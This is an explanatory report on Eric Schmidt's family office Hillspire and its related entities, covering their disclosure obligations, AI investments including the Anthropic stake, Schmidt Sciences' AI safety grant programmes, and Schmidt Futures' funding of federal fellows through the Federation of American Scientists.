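# Hillspire: Eric Schmidt's family office and its role in AI investment and policy

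## What Hillspire is and how it relates to Schmidt's charities

Hillspire, a private firm in Menlo Park, California, is the family office of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. It looks after the couple's investments, companies and charities. According to Family Office Hub's *The Eric Schmidt family office*, Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and then executive chairman of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, until 2017. Much of the family's wealth began as Google stock.

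Since then Schmidt has put money into AI companies, university research, Washington policy groups and fellowships for government staff. The money passes through a group of legal entities with similar names, several of them at the same address, and news coverage often attributes all of it to "Schmidt". The differences between the entities matter because the law requires some of them to publish every grant they pay, while Hillspire can keep nearly everything private.

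### Why a family office discloses so little

A family office handles work that a rich family would otherwise split among a bank, an accountant, a lawyer and household staff. It picks investments, prepares taxes, runs payrolls and often keeps the books of the family's foundations. US law regulates single-family offices lightly because they have no outside customers to protect. Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2011, such an office need not register as an investment adviser if it advises only "family clients", is owned by those clients and controlled by the family, and does not offer itself to the public as an adviser. A family charity counts as a client if all its funding comes from other family clients.

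Because of the exemption, the office does not have to file Form ADV, the public form on which a registered adviser reports its assets under management, headcount, owners and disciplinary record. A public company must give its shareholders audited accounts each year and results each quarter. A private foundation files Form 990-PF, a public tax return that lists its assets, its officers' pay, and its grants by recipient and amount. An exempt family office files none of these for itself. Outsiders learn about one mostly from disclosures required by other rules, such as the duty to report large holdings in listed companies, or from the tax returns of the charities it serves.

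### Size, staff and services

The fullest description of Hillspire is on the site of NCG, an association of grantmakers in Northern California, and seems to be in the office's own words. It calls Hillspire a management company "serving all the investments, foundations and activities" of the Schmidt family, including the Schmidt Family Foundation, the Schmidt Ocean Institute (a marine research charity) and Schmidt Futures. Massinvestor's *Hillspire*, an investor directory entry, dates the founding to 2006 and gives the main aim as long-term capital growth.

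Hillspire's job titles give a better idea of its daily work. Massinvestor lists Chuck Chai as president and chief investment officer, and MergerLinks, a database of corporate deals, lists Gregg Goldman as chief financial officer. Both entries are undated and may be out of date. Preqin's *Hillspire*, a profile for fund managers seeking investors, lists real estate directors and an officer for grants and philanthropic services. The asset classes it lists include private equity, venture capital, hedge funds, infrastructure and natural resources.

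According to *Dean's Corporate Advisory Board Member*, a page from UCLA's Samueli engineering school, Hillspire's chief technology officer, Jonathan Zhukovsky, works on its AI strategy, applies language models to manufacturing and supply chains, and connects systems that must comply with ITAR, the US rules on arms exports. An office that only bought shares and funds would have little use for this work. It makes more sense if Hillspire also runs software for the family's operating businesses.

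No first-hand document gives the value of Hillspire's assets. Massinvestor lists "more than $5 billion", without a date, while InforCapital's *Hillspire*, an entry updated in February 2026, lists $25 billion. Neither cites a filing or a statement from the office. Pipeline Road's *Hillspire*, another directory profile, describes the assets as undisclosed, which is the safest position. The $25 billion figure is close to Family Office Hub's $24 billion estimate of Schmidt's personal fortune. InforCapital may have mistaken his net worth for the firm's portfolio, though this is a guess.

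The staff numbers are only slightly better. Massinvestor gives more than 350, NCG and InforCapital more than 400, and Pipeline Road more than 700, a figure it credits to Family Office Hub in October 2025. Growth over several years could explain some of the spread. The NCG figure is the most likely to have come from Hillspire, and it covers employees "across all entities", including the charities. Massinvestor and Pipeline Road likewise count the people whom Hillspire supports. These three figures are therefore totals for the whole Schmidt group, and the number who work for the family office itself is unknown.

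### What the Alphabet filings document

One series of public documents, Schmidt's SEC filings on his Alphabet shares, does name Hillspire. An investor who owns more than 5 percent of a class of a listed company's voting shares must report it to the SEC. Investors who aren't seeking control can usually use a short form, Schedule 13G, as Schmidt does. The SEC's *Form SCHEDULE 13G/A* (2025), an index page for one of his amendments, is dated 18 February 2025 and lists a Menlo Park address for him, 1010 Alma Street. PortfolioSavvy's *Filer Snapshot*, which tracks such filings, shows the next amendment on 14 August 2025.

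CapEdge's *SCHEDULE 13G*, a copy of the February text, lists nine parties that file together: Schmidt as an individual, a family living trust, three charities (the Schmidt Ocean Institute, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation and the Schmidt Family Foundation) and four limited liability companies, or LLCs (Hillspire Holdings, Big Hen Group I, Special Strategies and Special Strategies II).

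According to Pipeline Road's summary of the August amendment, Schmidt is co-manager of Hillspire Holdings, LLC, which is a manager of the two Special Strategies companies and of Big Hen Group I. Managers of an LLC have roughly the authority that a board and chief executive have in a corporation, so these roles carry real control. This is the strongest evidence on record of Hillspire's role in the family's affairs, but it covers only those three companies. The filing lists the foundations alongside Hillspire Holdings as separate filers.

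Pipeline Road gives Hillspire Holdings, LLC as the family office's legal name. That may be wrong, since InforCapital calls the office Hillspire, LLC, and rich families commonly use one company to employ people and another to hold assets. It is safer to say only that Hillspire Holdings, which Schmidt co-manages, manages three companies in a group that reports Alphabet shares.

PortfolioSavvy lists the reported stake as 0.83 percent of Alphabet's Class A stock on 30 June 2025, far below the 5 percent at which holders must file. The tracker had nothing newer as of June 2026. The August amendment could be the last such filing.

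### The charities and the venture firm

Five other bodies recur in stories about Schmidt and AI. They differ in what they owe the public.

| Body | Legal form | What it must publish | Tie to Hillspire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Family Foundation | Private foundation | Annual Form 990-PF, with grants | Hillspire serves it |
| Fund for Strategic Innovation | Private foundation | Annual Form 990-PF, with grants | Files jointly with Hillspire Holdings on Alphabet shares |
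| Schmidt Futures | LLC | No public return | Hillspire serves it |
| Schmidt Sciences | Nonprofit, by its own description | Depends on how it is incorporated; the Fund's returns may cover it | Falls under "all" the family's activities, though directories do not name it |
| Innovation Endeavors | Venture capital firm | Limited adviser filings; no grant reports | Separate firm that Schmidt co-founded |

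Hillspire serves Schmidt's charities, according to NCG's description and, in slightly different words, most of the directories. GRI Institute's *Hillspire* entry, for instance, lists financial management, investment analysis and strategy. No source describes Hillspire as deciding what a charity funds. The Schmidts head both Hillspire and the charities, but that does not mean the office controls the foundations.

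The Schmidt Family Foundation has the least to do with AI. Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded it in 2006, the same year as Hillspire, and Wendy Schmidt is its president, according to Climate Central's *Wendy Schmidt, Founding Board Member*. Her philanthropy there focuses on clean energy, food systems, oceans and human rights, much of it through the 11th Hour Project grant programme.

The Fund for Strategic Innovation matters much more here. Altss' directory entry, *Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation*, dates the Fund to 2014 and describes it as the parent of both Schmidt Sciences and the Special Competitive Studies Project, the private AI policy group that Schmidt set up in 2021. If that is right, the Fund's tax returns are the best public record of what those two organizations spend. The company Granted, which sells research on grantmakers, calculates from the returns that the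 Fund gave away 27 percent of its assets in the 2023 fiscal year and 14 percent in 2024, well above the roughly 5 percent that federal tax law requires of private foundations. The returns also show an equity interest in an LLC, Convergent Research, so the Fund's support is not always a plain grant.

Unlike a foundation, an LLC such as Schmidt Futures can make grants, invest for profit and pay for advocacy from the same pool of money, without disclosing who received it. Outsiders can therefore trace a Schmidt Futures programme only if the money came from another entity that reports its spending, such as the Fund, or if the recipient disclosed it. However, the LLC's owners get no tax deduction for the money they put in until the LLC passes it on to a charity.

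### From Schmidt Futures to Schmidt Sciences

The Schmidts founded Schmidt Futures in 2017, with headquarters in New York and offices in Washington and London. In its early years, it focused as much on people as on science. EA Forum's *Schmidt Futures*, a reference page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, records a $1 billion commitment in 2019 to scholarships and mentoring for talented young people. Schmidt Futures also gave smaller sums to groups such as the forecasting site Metaculus and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

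Schmidt Sciences launched publicly in January 2024. Its *News and Updates*, a running list of announcements and press coverage, dates the first report to 17 January, when an Axios headline called it a "new science charity". Some of its work was older, because existing science programmes continued under the new name. By March 2024 Schmidt Sciences was naming the second group of early-career fellows in AI2050, a programme that Schmidt Futures had started. *News and Updates* also includes a January 2022 item on a software engineering network at Cambridge, under a headline that names Schmidt Sciences as the partner two years before the organisation existed. In late summer 2024 the University of Kansas announced a joint "Schmidt Futures" grant, which Philanthropy News Digest credited to Schmidt Sciences a few days later.

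Schmidt Sciences describes itself as a nonprofit with interests in AI and advanced computing, astrophysics and space, the biosciences, climate, and how science works. It marked the end of its second year of operations in its 2025 impact report.

Schmidt Futures' science work has moved to Schmidt Sciences. When Wendy Schmidt (2026) published *Three centuries of science is something to celebrate* in June, Fortune introduced her as a co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, among other bodies. It is harder to establish what is left of Schmidt Futures. InforCapital still listed it among the bodies that Hillspire manages in February 2026, but directories copy each other and keep old names for years. Schmidt Futures has no public return, so its present staff and budget are unknown.

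### AI2050

AI2050 is a fellowship programme for people who research AI. Schmidt Futures launched it in 2022 with $125 million to spend over five years. The programme asks applicants to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has been hugely beneficial, then work on a problem that had to be solved along the way. This includes much besides safety, so the EA Forum's description of the money as funding for AI safety researchers is too narrow. Schmidt Sciences now runs the programme, and Eric Schmidt co-chairs it with James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google.

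The money goes to individual academics, chosen in yearly groups. In December 2024, Schmidt Sciences chose 25 fellows and promised them up to $12 million over two years (Schmidt Sciences, 2024). Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* (2025) reported that another 28, including the Oxford engineering professor Philip Torr, shared more than $18 million in November 2025. The 2025 awards last three years, and seven of the 28 recipients were senior fellows, according to the American Bazaar. MIT News lists Surya Ganguli and Luke Zettlemoyer among the senior fellows. The average award rose from at most $480,000 to about $640,000, but the amount per year fell slightly because the 2025 awards last longer.

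After four rounds, AI2050 had 99 fellows at 42 institutions in eight countries. A fifth group followed on 1 October 2026. ELLIS, a European network of AI laboratories, counts 28 fellows in it, six senior and 22 early-career. *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (Moore and Halpern, 2026) lists five of them at MIT: Sendhil Mullainathan, Alex Damian, Bailey Flanigan, Yunha Hwang and Manish Raghavan. Mullainathan is an economist, which gives some sense of the range of fields the programme covers.

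### Grants for AI safety research

AI safety research has a separate, smaller budget. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced $10 million for 27 projects that February, or about $370,000 each. By comparison, Schmidt Sciences committed $45 million to carbon cycle research in October 2025 and $33 million to an account of the world's fresh water in March 2026.

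The 27 projects develop methods for testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to make them less likely to cause harm, make errors or be misused. The recipients hold different views of the danger. Yoshua Bengio, of the Mila institute in Quebec, is among the best-known scientists warning of catastrophe from AI, while Arvind Narayanan, of Princeton, co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book sceptical of claims about the technology. Zico Kolter, of Carnegie Mellon, sits on the board of OpenAI. Daniel Kang and Bo Li, both at the University of Illinois, are also recipients (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*). The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, gave the projects computing time, and OpenAI gave them access to its models. Researchers who study commercial models can hardly avoid relying on such access, but it means that a company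 under examination supplied some of the projects' resources.

Schmidt Sciences also pays into funds that others run. In July 2025 it joined the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads and which pays for research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The project started with more than £15 million from a coalition that also included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. AISI later announced the first 60 grants and a total of £27 million. Both amounts combine money from several funders, so neither shows how much Schmidt Sciences gave. Kolter and Bengio, whose work Schmidt Sciences funds, both sit on the project's advisory board. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Schmidt Sciences as a donor to a second shared fund, alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

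The 2026 calls for proposals are more ambitious. The main one, Science of Trustworthy AI, opened on 18 February, according to Granted, and closed on 17 May. Applicants could request up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and possibly more, over one to three years. Schmidt Sciences made clear it preferred the larger projects. A single large award could equal half the funding of the 2025 programme.

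The call has three aims. The first is to explain why safety-trained models still learn goals that fail later, for instance when conditions differ from those in training ("distribution shift"), when someone pressures the model, or when a conversation runs long. If researchers understood the causes, they might be able to forecast such failures before a model's release.

The second aim covers measurement and repair. A safety test is of little use unless it measures the trait it is meant to measure (construct validity) and its results predict what the model does elsewhere (predictive validity). Schmidt Sciences lists proposing a new benchmark without arguing for its validity as a common reason for rejecting proposals. It also wants interventions that change what a model learns, since training that only changes what a model says may leave the underlying goal in place.

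Under the third aim, researchers look for ways to supervise systems whose work no human can check directly, and study the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. Schmidt Sciences may group these projects together to get experimental results sooner. Universities, national laboratories, nonprofit institutes and individual researchers anywhere in the world could apply if they kept overheads to 10 percent or less.

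Two narrower calls for proposals ran in the same year. One was a pilot in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered $300,000 to $1 million for new methods of detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour, with a deadline of 26 May. The other was about AI agents, programs that act on their own, and the risks that arise when many of them share digital systems. Testing a single agent would not reveal these risks. Schmidt Sciences issued this call with Google DeepMind, Google.org, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government research agency. University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* lists awards of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million and a deadline of 8 August.

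Applicants to the main call were due to hear back in the summer of 2026. The Schmidt Sciences news list, with entries up to 1 October, included no announcement of winners.

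## The AI companies that Hillspire and Schmidt have backed

Hillspire can buy a stake in an AI company directly, and Schmidt can invest in his own name or through a trust or company he controls. Either can also commit money to a venture capital fund, whose managers then pick the start-ups. An investor in a fund, known as a limited partner, owns a share of the fund rather than of the companies in it, and usually has no say over what it buys. S&P Global (2026) excludes these commitments from its total for family offices' direct investments.

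Radical Ventures, a Toronto firm that invests mainly in AI, is the clearest example of Hillspire backing AI companies through a fund. BetaKit's *Radical Ventures launches $800-million USD AI growth fund* cites a Financial Times report that Schmidt's family office had backed a $550 million Radical fund, launched in 2023. Radical's portfolio includes Cohere, which develops large language models, and the self-driving company Waabi. Backing one fund does not give Hillspire a share in everything Radical owns, and the size of its commitment is not public.

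In 2025 Radical closed a $650 million fund to replace the 2023 one. A Canadian pension fund put in $75 million, and Radical told BetaKit that it could not name the other backers (*Radical Ventures holds $650-million USD final close for new early-stage AI fund*). Family Office Hub's *Eric Schmidt family office invests in Radical Ventures AI fund* (2025) lists Hillspire as an investor in the new fund, citing "prior reporting", which is probably the Financial Times report about the old fund. Hillspire's commitment may have carried over, but nobody has confirmed it.

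Schmidt co-founded the venture firm Innovation Endeavors, which raises its own funds. Fierce Biotech's *Ex-Google CEO's early-stage fund adds $630M with new biotech bets at forefront* describes one of $630 million. The firm's deals are not Hillspire's, even when some of the money is Schmidt's.

### Why databases merge the investors

Investor databases often treat all of this as one investor. A start-up announcing a funding round tends to name the famous person behind the money, while a little-known LLC may hold the shares. The database has to list the deal under some profile, and Hillspire's is an obvious choice.

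For example, anyone who combined the Family Office Hub and Signal databases could count the same money for Commonwealth Fusion Systems twice. Family Office Hub's *The 10 most active US family offices in 2025* credits the investment in the company, which is developing fusion power, to Hillspire. Signal's *Investing Profile* of Schmidt presents him as a founding partner at Innovation Endeavors and lists the company's $860 million round of August 2025.

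### The 2025 ranking

The business broadcaster CNBC's first Family Office 15 ranks large US family offices by the number of direct investments they made in 2025. It uses a database of this kind from FINTRX, a company that sells data on private wealth, along with CNBC's own reporting. Hillspire came first with 15 investments, most of them in AI, according to the CNBC text reposted as Raptor Group's *Inside Wealth Family Office 15*. Jeff Bezos's office was a close second. The 15 offices made a little over 120 investments in total, so Hillspire accounted for roughly one in eight. CNBC asked the offices for comment, and about half declined.

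CNBC named three of Hillspire's companies:

- Gradium, a Paris company that grew out of the French lab Kyutai, develops AI voices that respond almost instantly.
- Reflection AI, which two former Google DeepMind researchers founded, wants to be an open-source alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic.
- Peek sells software to travel businesses and runs a marketplace for tours and experiences.

CNBC also mentioned a fusion company, presumably Commonwealth. FINTRX credited Hillspire with investments in the rocket maker Relativity Space and the biotech company Imprint Labs in the first half of the year, and with a 2025 investment in SandboxAQ, an AI company that Schmidt chairs. Of the seven companies named, only Gradium, Reflection AI and SandboxAQ are plainly AI companies. If most of the 15 deals were in AI, there were at least eight AI deals, so the coverage leaves several unnamed.

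The ranking's biggest limitation is that it ignores deal size, and CNBC published no amounts. An office that put $1 billion into one company would rank below an office that put $100,000 into each of two. Relativity Space, where Schmidt is executive chairman, and Peek each add one to Hillspire's total. The count also excludes real estate and money placed through funds, and CNBC warned that it might have missed deals.

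The CNBC ranking counts deals, so it can only show which family offices invest most often. It can't show which are investing "most aggressively", as FINTRX's *CNBC’s Family Office 15* suggests, or support Family Office Hub's description of a "multi-billion dollar commitment to AI infrastructure" led by Hillspire. Hillspire's one year in first place is also little evidence of a long-term lead. An earlier CNBC list, which NBC DFW carried, ranked Maelstrom, a Hong Kong office, first for 2024, though that list covered offices worldwide.

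### SandboxAQ

SandboxAQ, whose "AQ" stands for AI and quantum, started inside Alphabet in 2016 and became a separate company in March 2022. Its main products are what it calls large quantitative models, which are used for numerical problems in fields such as drug development, materials science and finance. It also sells cybersecurity software.

Schmidt was an investor in SandboxAQ at its launch and chairman of its board, according to The Quantum Insider (2022). He later joined a $300 million round that valued the company at $5.6 billion, almost double its 2022 valuation, according to The Information. In April 2025, SandboxAQ (2025) announced that Google and Nvidia had joined its latest round, which raised more than $450 million, and named Schmidt among its backers.

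FINTRX's *5 Family Offices Backing AI-Driven Cybersecurity Ventures* (2025) instead credits Hillspire with taking part in four SandboxAQ rounds between 2022 and 2025. It also lists Hillspire as co-leader of a $45 million round in 2022 for Stairwell, which uses AI to spot new variants of malicious software. FINTRX may know which legal entity paid, or it may file Schmidt's personal investments under his family office. If it does the latter, some of the 15 deals in the 2025 ranking could also be Schmidt's own.

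### Goodfire and other deals of 2026

Goodfire works on interpretability, a field for which Schmidt Sciences opened a pilot call for grant proposals in 2026. Developers usually train a model on large amounts of data and judge it by its output, without knowing which internal parts produce a given behaviour. Goodfire looks for those parts, then tries to change or monitor them. It sells a platform for doing this, which has two main uses.

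The first use is building better models. Goodfire halved a language model's hallucinations, or made-up statements, by using signals from inside the model to guide its training. The second is scientific discovery, because a model trained on biological data may have picked up patterns that no researcher has noticed. Goodfire examined one such model, built by Prima Mente, and found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease.

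In February 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, names "Eric Schmidt" among the investors. A month later, CNBC's *Family offices double down on AI as startup fundraising hits record* credited the investment to Hillspire, as did Family Office Hub's *Eric Schmidt family office invests in Goodfire*. CNBC's article draws on FINTRX data, so it may not be independent confirmation. Goodfire's wording is the safer guide to how Schmidt appeared in the deal, though a Hillspire entity could still hold the shares.

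CNBC suggested that Goodfire's work could benefit Hillspire's other AI holdings, which is plausible because any AI developer would like to know why its models fail. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had invested in Goodfire's previous round, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*.

Goodfire appears to be the most recent AI investment that news coverage credits to Hillspire by name. In October 2026, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *Eric Schmidt’s Anthropic stake set for huge windfall* (2026), listed three more of Schmidt's AI investments: Reflection AI; Mistral AI, a French developer of language models; and World Labs, whose software generates three-dimensional worlds from text and images. Bloomberg did not date these investments or specify which investment vehicle made them, but it noted that PitchBook,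 another investor database, associates Hillspire with hundreds of venture deals.

### The Anthropic stake

Schmidt's most valuable AI investment could be in Anthropic. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg for the same report that he owned about 1 percent of the company, having invested tens of millions of dollars in its first large funding round. Schmidt and Anthropic declined to comment, and Bloomberg could not establish whether he had sold any shares since.

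The original investment is well documented. Anthropic (2021) announced its $124 million Series A in May 2021, when Schmidt still chaired a federal commission on AI, and listed him among the participants. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round. The 1 percent figure has weaker support because it comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources, and later articles repeat it.

None of these accounts says that Hillspire holds the stake. Anthropic named Schmidt, and Bloomberg mentioned Hillspire only as one of several vehicles he has used. *Google's Former CEO Quietly Owns 1% of Anthropic* (Ehsan, 2026) called the investment a "personal check", but it appeared hours after Bloomberg's article and may only loosely paraphrase it. Schmidt holds some of his Alphabet shares through a trust and LLCs, so he may hold this stake in a similar way. The stake is best described as Schmidt's, with its legal owner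 unknown.

Anthropic's stock market filings may never settle the question. US rules require a company that goes public to list the holdings of its directors, top executives and anyone who owns more than 5 percent of a class of its voting shares. An investor who owns 1 percent and is not a director or top executive doesn't have to be listed unless he sells shares in the offering.

#### What 1 percent is worth

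Fortune (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at $83 each. They closed the first day up 17 percent, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press (November 2026) in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A 1 percent stake was therefore worth $9.65 billion at the May valuation and about $17.5 billion after the first day of trading.

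Fortune (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* that by 4 December Anthropic's shares stood about 45 percent above the offer price. At that price, about $120 a share, and with the same number of shares as on the first day, Anthropic would be worth about $2.17 trillion and 1 percent of it about $21.7 billion. Osmonbekov (2026) used a similar figure before the listing in *Eric Schmidt’s path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall*, based on a target valuation of $2 trillion.

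All of these sums are based on Schmidt still owning exactly 1 percent, and he may well own less. Bloomberg reported that figure a month before the listing, and when a company sells new shares, its existing owners' shares become a smaller fraction of the total.

A market value of $1.75 trillion at about $97 a share implies about 18 billion Anthropic shares, and the base offering was 980 million. If all of those were new, an investor who held 1 percent beforehand and bought nothing would have ended up with about 0.95 percent, worth $16.5 billion on the first day instead of $17.5 billion. Anthropic also had convertible debt, which lenders can exchange for shares, and any conversion not already counted in Bloomberg's figure would reduce the stake further.

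Dilution also explains how Schmidt could have started with a much larger share of the company. Bloomberg, citing PitchBook, put Anthropic's 2021 valuation at $461 million. If that included the new money, an investment of $20 million, the minimum for "tens of millions," would have bought about 4.3 percent. Later rounds raised far more. The May 2026 round alone would have given its investors 6.7 percent of the company, if the $965 billion valuation included their money. Schmidt may have bought or sold shares since 2021, but his stake could have fallen to 1 percent without any sale.

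For the same reason, the rise in Anthropic's valuation overstates Schmidt's return. Bloomberg calculated that at $2 trillion, Anthropic would be worth more than 4,300 times its 2021 valuation. A 1 percent stake would then be worth $20 billion, at most 1,000 times his investment if he put in $20 million, and 400 times if he put in $50 million. Even so, $20 billion would add about a third to Schmidt's fortune, which Bloomberg estimated at $57.5 billion before counting the stake. That estimate is more than double Family Office Hub's.

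### What a minority stake gives its owner

Schmidt therefore has a large financial interest in Anthropic's success, but this does not by itself give him control of the company. Shareholders whose shares carry votes can vote on matters such as the election of directors. Management and the board normally decide safety policy, such as which tests a model must pass before release, and an investor with 1 percent of the votes can't choose the board alone.

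Even a much bigger stake may not give an investor a formal say in how a company is run. Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic in 2025 but had no voting rights, board seat or right to send an observer to board meetings, according to court documents that Data Center Dynamics described. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's stake was still about 14 percent in June 2026, under a contractual limit of 15 percent. Google has another source of leverage, though, because it supplies Anthropic with computing power.

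Investors who want a board seat usually have to negotiate one. Anthropic said that Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital, joined its board "in connection with" Spark's investment in its third large round. Anthropic mentioned no such arrangement for Schmidt in its 2021 announcement. His position is much stronger at SandboxAQ, where as chairman he has a formal part in the board's decisions, whatever the size of his stake.

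## How Schmidt Futures helped pay for government staff

In 2021 and 2022, Schmidt Futures helped pay temporary staff at several federal agencies by giving money to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the science policy nonprofit that paid them. Some of them worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. Alex Thompson of the news outlet Politico investigated the arrangement twice in 2022.

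The popular claim that Schmidt paid the salaries of dozens of Biden officials goes further than what Thompson found. However, one internal email suggests that Schmidt Futures was more directly involved in at least one appointment than its public statement implied.

### How the money reached federal posts

The arrangement relied on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA), which lets someone from outside the federal government work temporarily in an agency. The agency, the outside employer or both may pay the salary.

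According to *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, a Congressional Research Service study (Blevins and Roan, 2023), state and local governments, universities, tribal governments and federally funded research centres can all send staff, but commercial companies cannot. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its main functions is to offer services such as research or professional advice to governments, or to universities concerned with public management.

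Schmidt Futures is a limited liability company, so it could not sponsor anyone itself. Its chief innovation officer, Tom Kalil, knew the rule. In a 2019 podcast he noted that for-profit companies were ineligible and called the IPA programme "very underappreciated", according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, a critical report of December 2022. The money went through FAS instead:

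1. Schmidt Futures and other donors gave money to FAS.
2. FAS used it for the Talent Hub, which it launched in 2021 under its Day One Project, a programme that develops policy proposals and recruits experts for government.
3. A federal agency chose someone for a temporary post.
4. FAS paid that person's salary during the assignment and called most of them Impact Fellows.

People on IPA assignments may lead projects, set deadlines and assign tasks, but they may not rate, reward or discipline federal employees. Blevins and Roan point out that the government's guidance doesn't specifically address policymaking. Federal ethics laws, including conflict-of-interest rules, apply to these staff.

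### The March 2022 investigation

On 28 March 2022, Thompson reported that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid two people at OSTP. More than a dozen of the office's employees had been associates of Schmidt, according to a summary of the article in Becker's Hospital Review, *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden’s Science and Technology Office*. A staff list from that May showed 140 people at OSTP, including those paid by other agencies and organisations (Bravender and Brugger, 2022, *Meet the climate and energy wonks in Biden’s embattled science office*), so the associates made up roughly a tenth of the office.

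The finding that Schmidt Futures helped pay two people is firmer, because "associate" can mean a much weaker tie than a salary. One of the two was Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. In August 2021 Elaine Ho, then OSTP's deputy chief of staff for workforce, wrote in an email that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for him. She added that he would join as a "Day One" fellow and that she had already contacted FAS. The Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2023) quoted Politico's account of the email in a letter to OSTP and noted that it was unclear why the Energy Department was involved.

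Aidinoff spent six weeks on the fellowship, which ended when he became OSTP's acting chief of staff. Some accounts make this order unclear. For example, the Daily Beast's *Whistleblower Alleges Former Google CEO Has Unprecedented Sway* includes "Chief of Staff Marc Aidinoff" among the employees whose pay Schmidt and his charity funded. According to Grassley, the money had stopped by the time Aidinoff held that job.

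Rachel Wallace, then OSTP's general counsel, told Politico that her legal team had noticed "a large number of staff with financial connections to Schmidt Futures". She feared that the organisation was gaining influence through them. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an article for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, reports that the lawyers also urged one employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. It also cites Politico's finding that two OSTP officials still worked part-time at the Broad Institute, a biomedical centre whose board Schmidt chaired and which OSTP's director, Eric Lander, had run.

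#### The Wallace complaint

Wallace had filed a whistleblower complaint on 10 March, before Thompson's article appeared. It went to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that protects federal employees, and to committees in both houses of Congress.

Most of the complaint concerned Lander's treatment of staff. It accused him of bullying, of retaliating against Wallace and eventually demoting her, and of making management decisions before the Senate had confirmed him (Pager, 2022, *Whistleblower alleges bullying, ethical lapses at White House science office*). It also alleged that he let staff take outside funding after Wallace had warned him that this broke ethics rules.

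A White House official told Pager that ethics lawyers had approved the funding, but Pager does not identify them. OSTP's general counsel is also its designated ethics official, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2022), and Wallace was general counsel until her demotion. The approval presumably came from her successor or from lawyers elsewhere in the White House, so the dispute may have been between government lawyers over what the rules allowed.

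Lander disputed the complaint. A White House inquiry had found credible evidence that he bullied staff, but it also found that he had reassigned Wallace properly. Lander resigned on 7 February 2022, after Politico reported the bullying findings and seven weeks before it published its article on Schmidt. News coverage mostly cited his conduct at work, so the Schmidt funding doesn't explain his resignation.

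### The December 2022 investigation

On 22 December 2022, Thompson reported that Schmidt was helping to fund the salaries of more than two dozen officials through FAS. The Washington Times (2022) lists agencies where Politico found past or present fellows, including the departments of Energy, Education, Transportation and Homeland Security, the Federal Trade Commission and two White House councils. But the newspaper's own summary carelessly describes all the posts as White House jobs, although most of the agencies it lists are outside the White House. It also says Schmidt Futures covered the salaries, when Schmidt Futures was one of several donors.

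The Tech Transparency Project reached a similar number that week, counting at least 24 fellows. Campaign for Accountability, the watchdog group that runs the project, published the count in a press release, *TTP Report* (2022), that also accuses Schmidt of trying to "install his allies" in government. The FAS website listed 22 fellows, and archived copies showed two more whose names had disappeared, which presumably makes up the 24.

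Two names disappeared from FAS's list of fellows, and the Tech Transparency Project suspected that FAS was hiding one of them, Jonathan Lipman. He had a post at the General Services Administration and was also a product manager at Schmidt Futures. His name disappeared between 23 and 29 March, around the time of Thompson's first article. The timing and the overlap between his roles are suspicious, but the other missing fellow, who worked on climate at the Energy Department, had no known connection to Schmidt. FAS may have removed names when assignments ended.

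The donor in this reporting is Schmidt Futures. Politico's December article, the Tech Transparency Project's report, Grassley's letter and the summaries of the March article don't name Hillspire. Hillspire serves Schmidt Futures, so its staff could have handled the paperwork for the gifts, but there is no evidence that they did.

### How many salaries Schmidt Futures paid for

The Day One Project had other donors. Schmidt Futures replied to the March article the same day with its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022), in which it described itself as "just one of 20 organizations or initiatives" that contributed. According to FAS, no funder gave as much as 30 percent of the project's money.

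Schmidt Futures gave less than 30 percent of the money. If FAS spread the money evenly, that share would cover the equivalent of at most about seven of the 24 salaries, and fewer if FAS spent some of it on things other than pay. Other donors would have covered the rest. Thompson accurately describes Schmidt as "helping" to fund the posts, but a headline that credits him with two dozen salaries overstates his share.

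Still, "one of 20" may understate the organisation's importance, because a leading donor with friends on the staff can shape a programme without paying for most of it. An equal share among 20 donors would be 5 percent, so one donor could give several times that and stay below 30 percent. The Tech Transparency Project cites an article in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology* that credits Schmidt Futures with leading the effort to create the Day One Project. FAS's 2021 annual report lists Schmidt Futures first among the funders. Kalil and a colleague, Kumar Garg, spoke at the launch, and the project's website ran a series of interviews called "Kalil's Corner".

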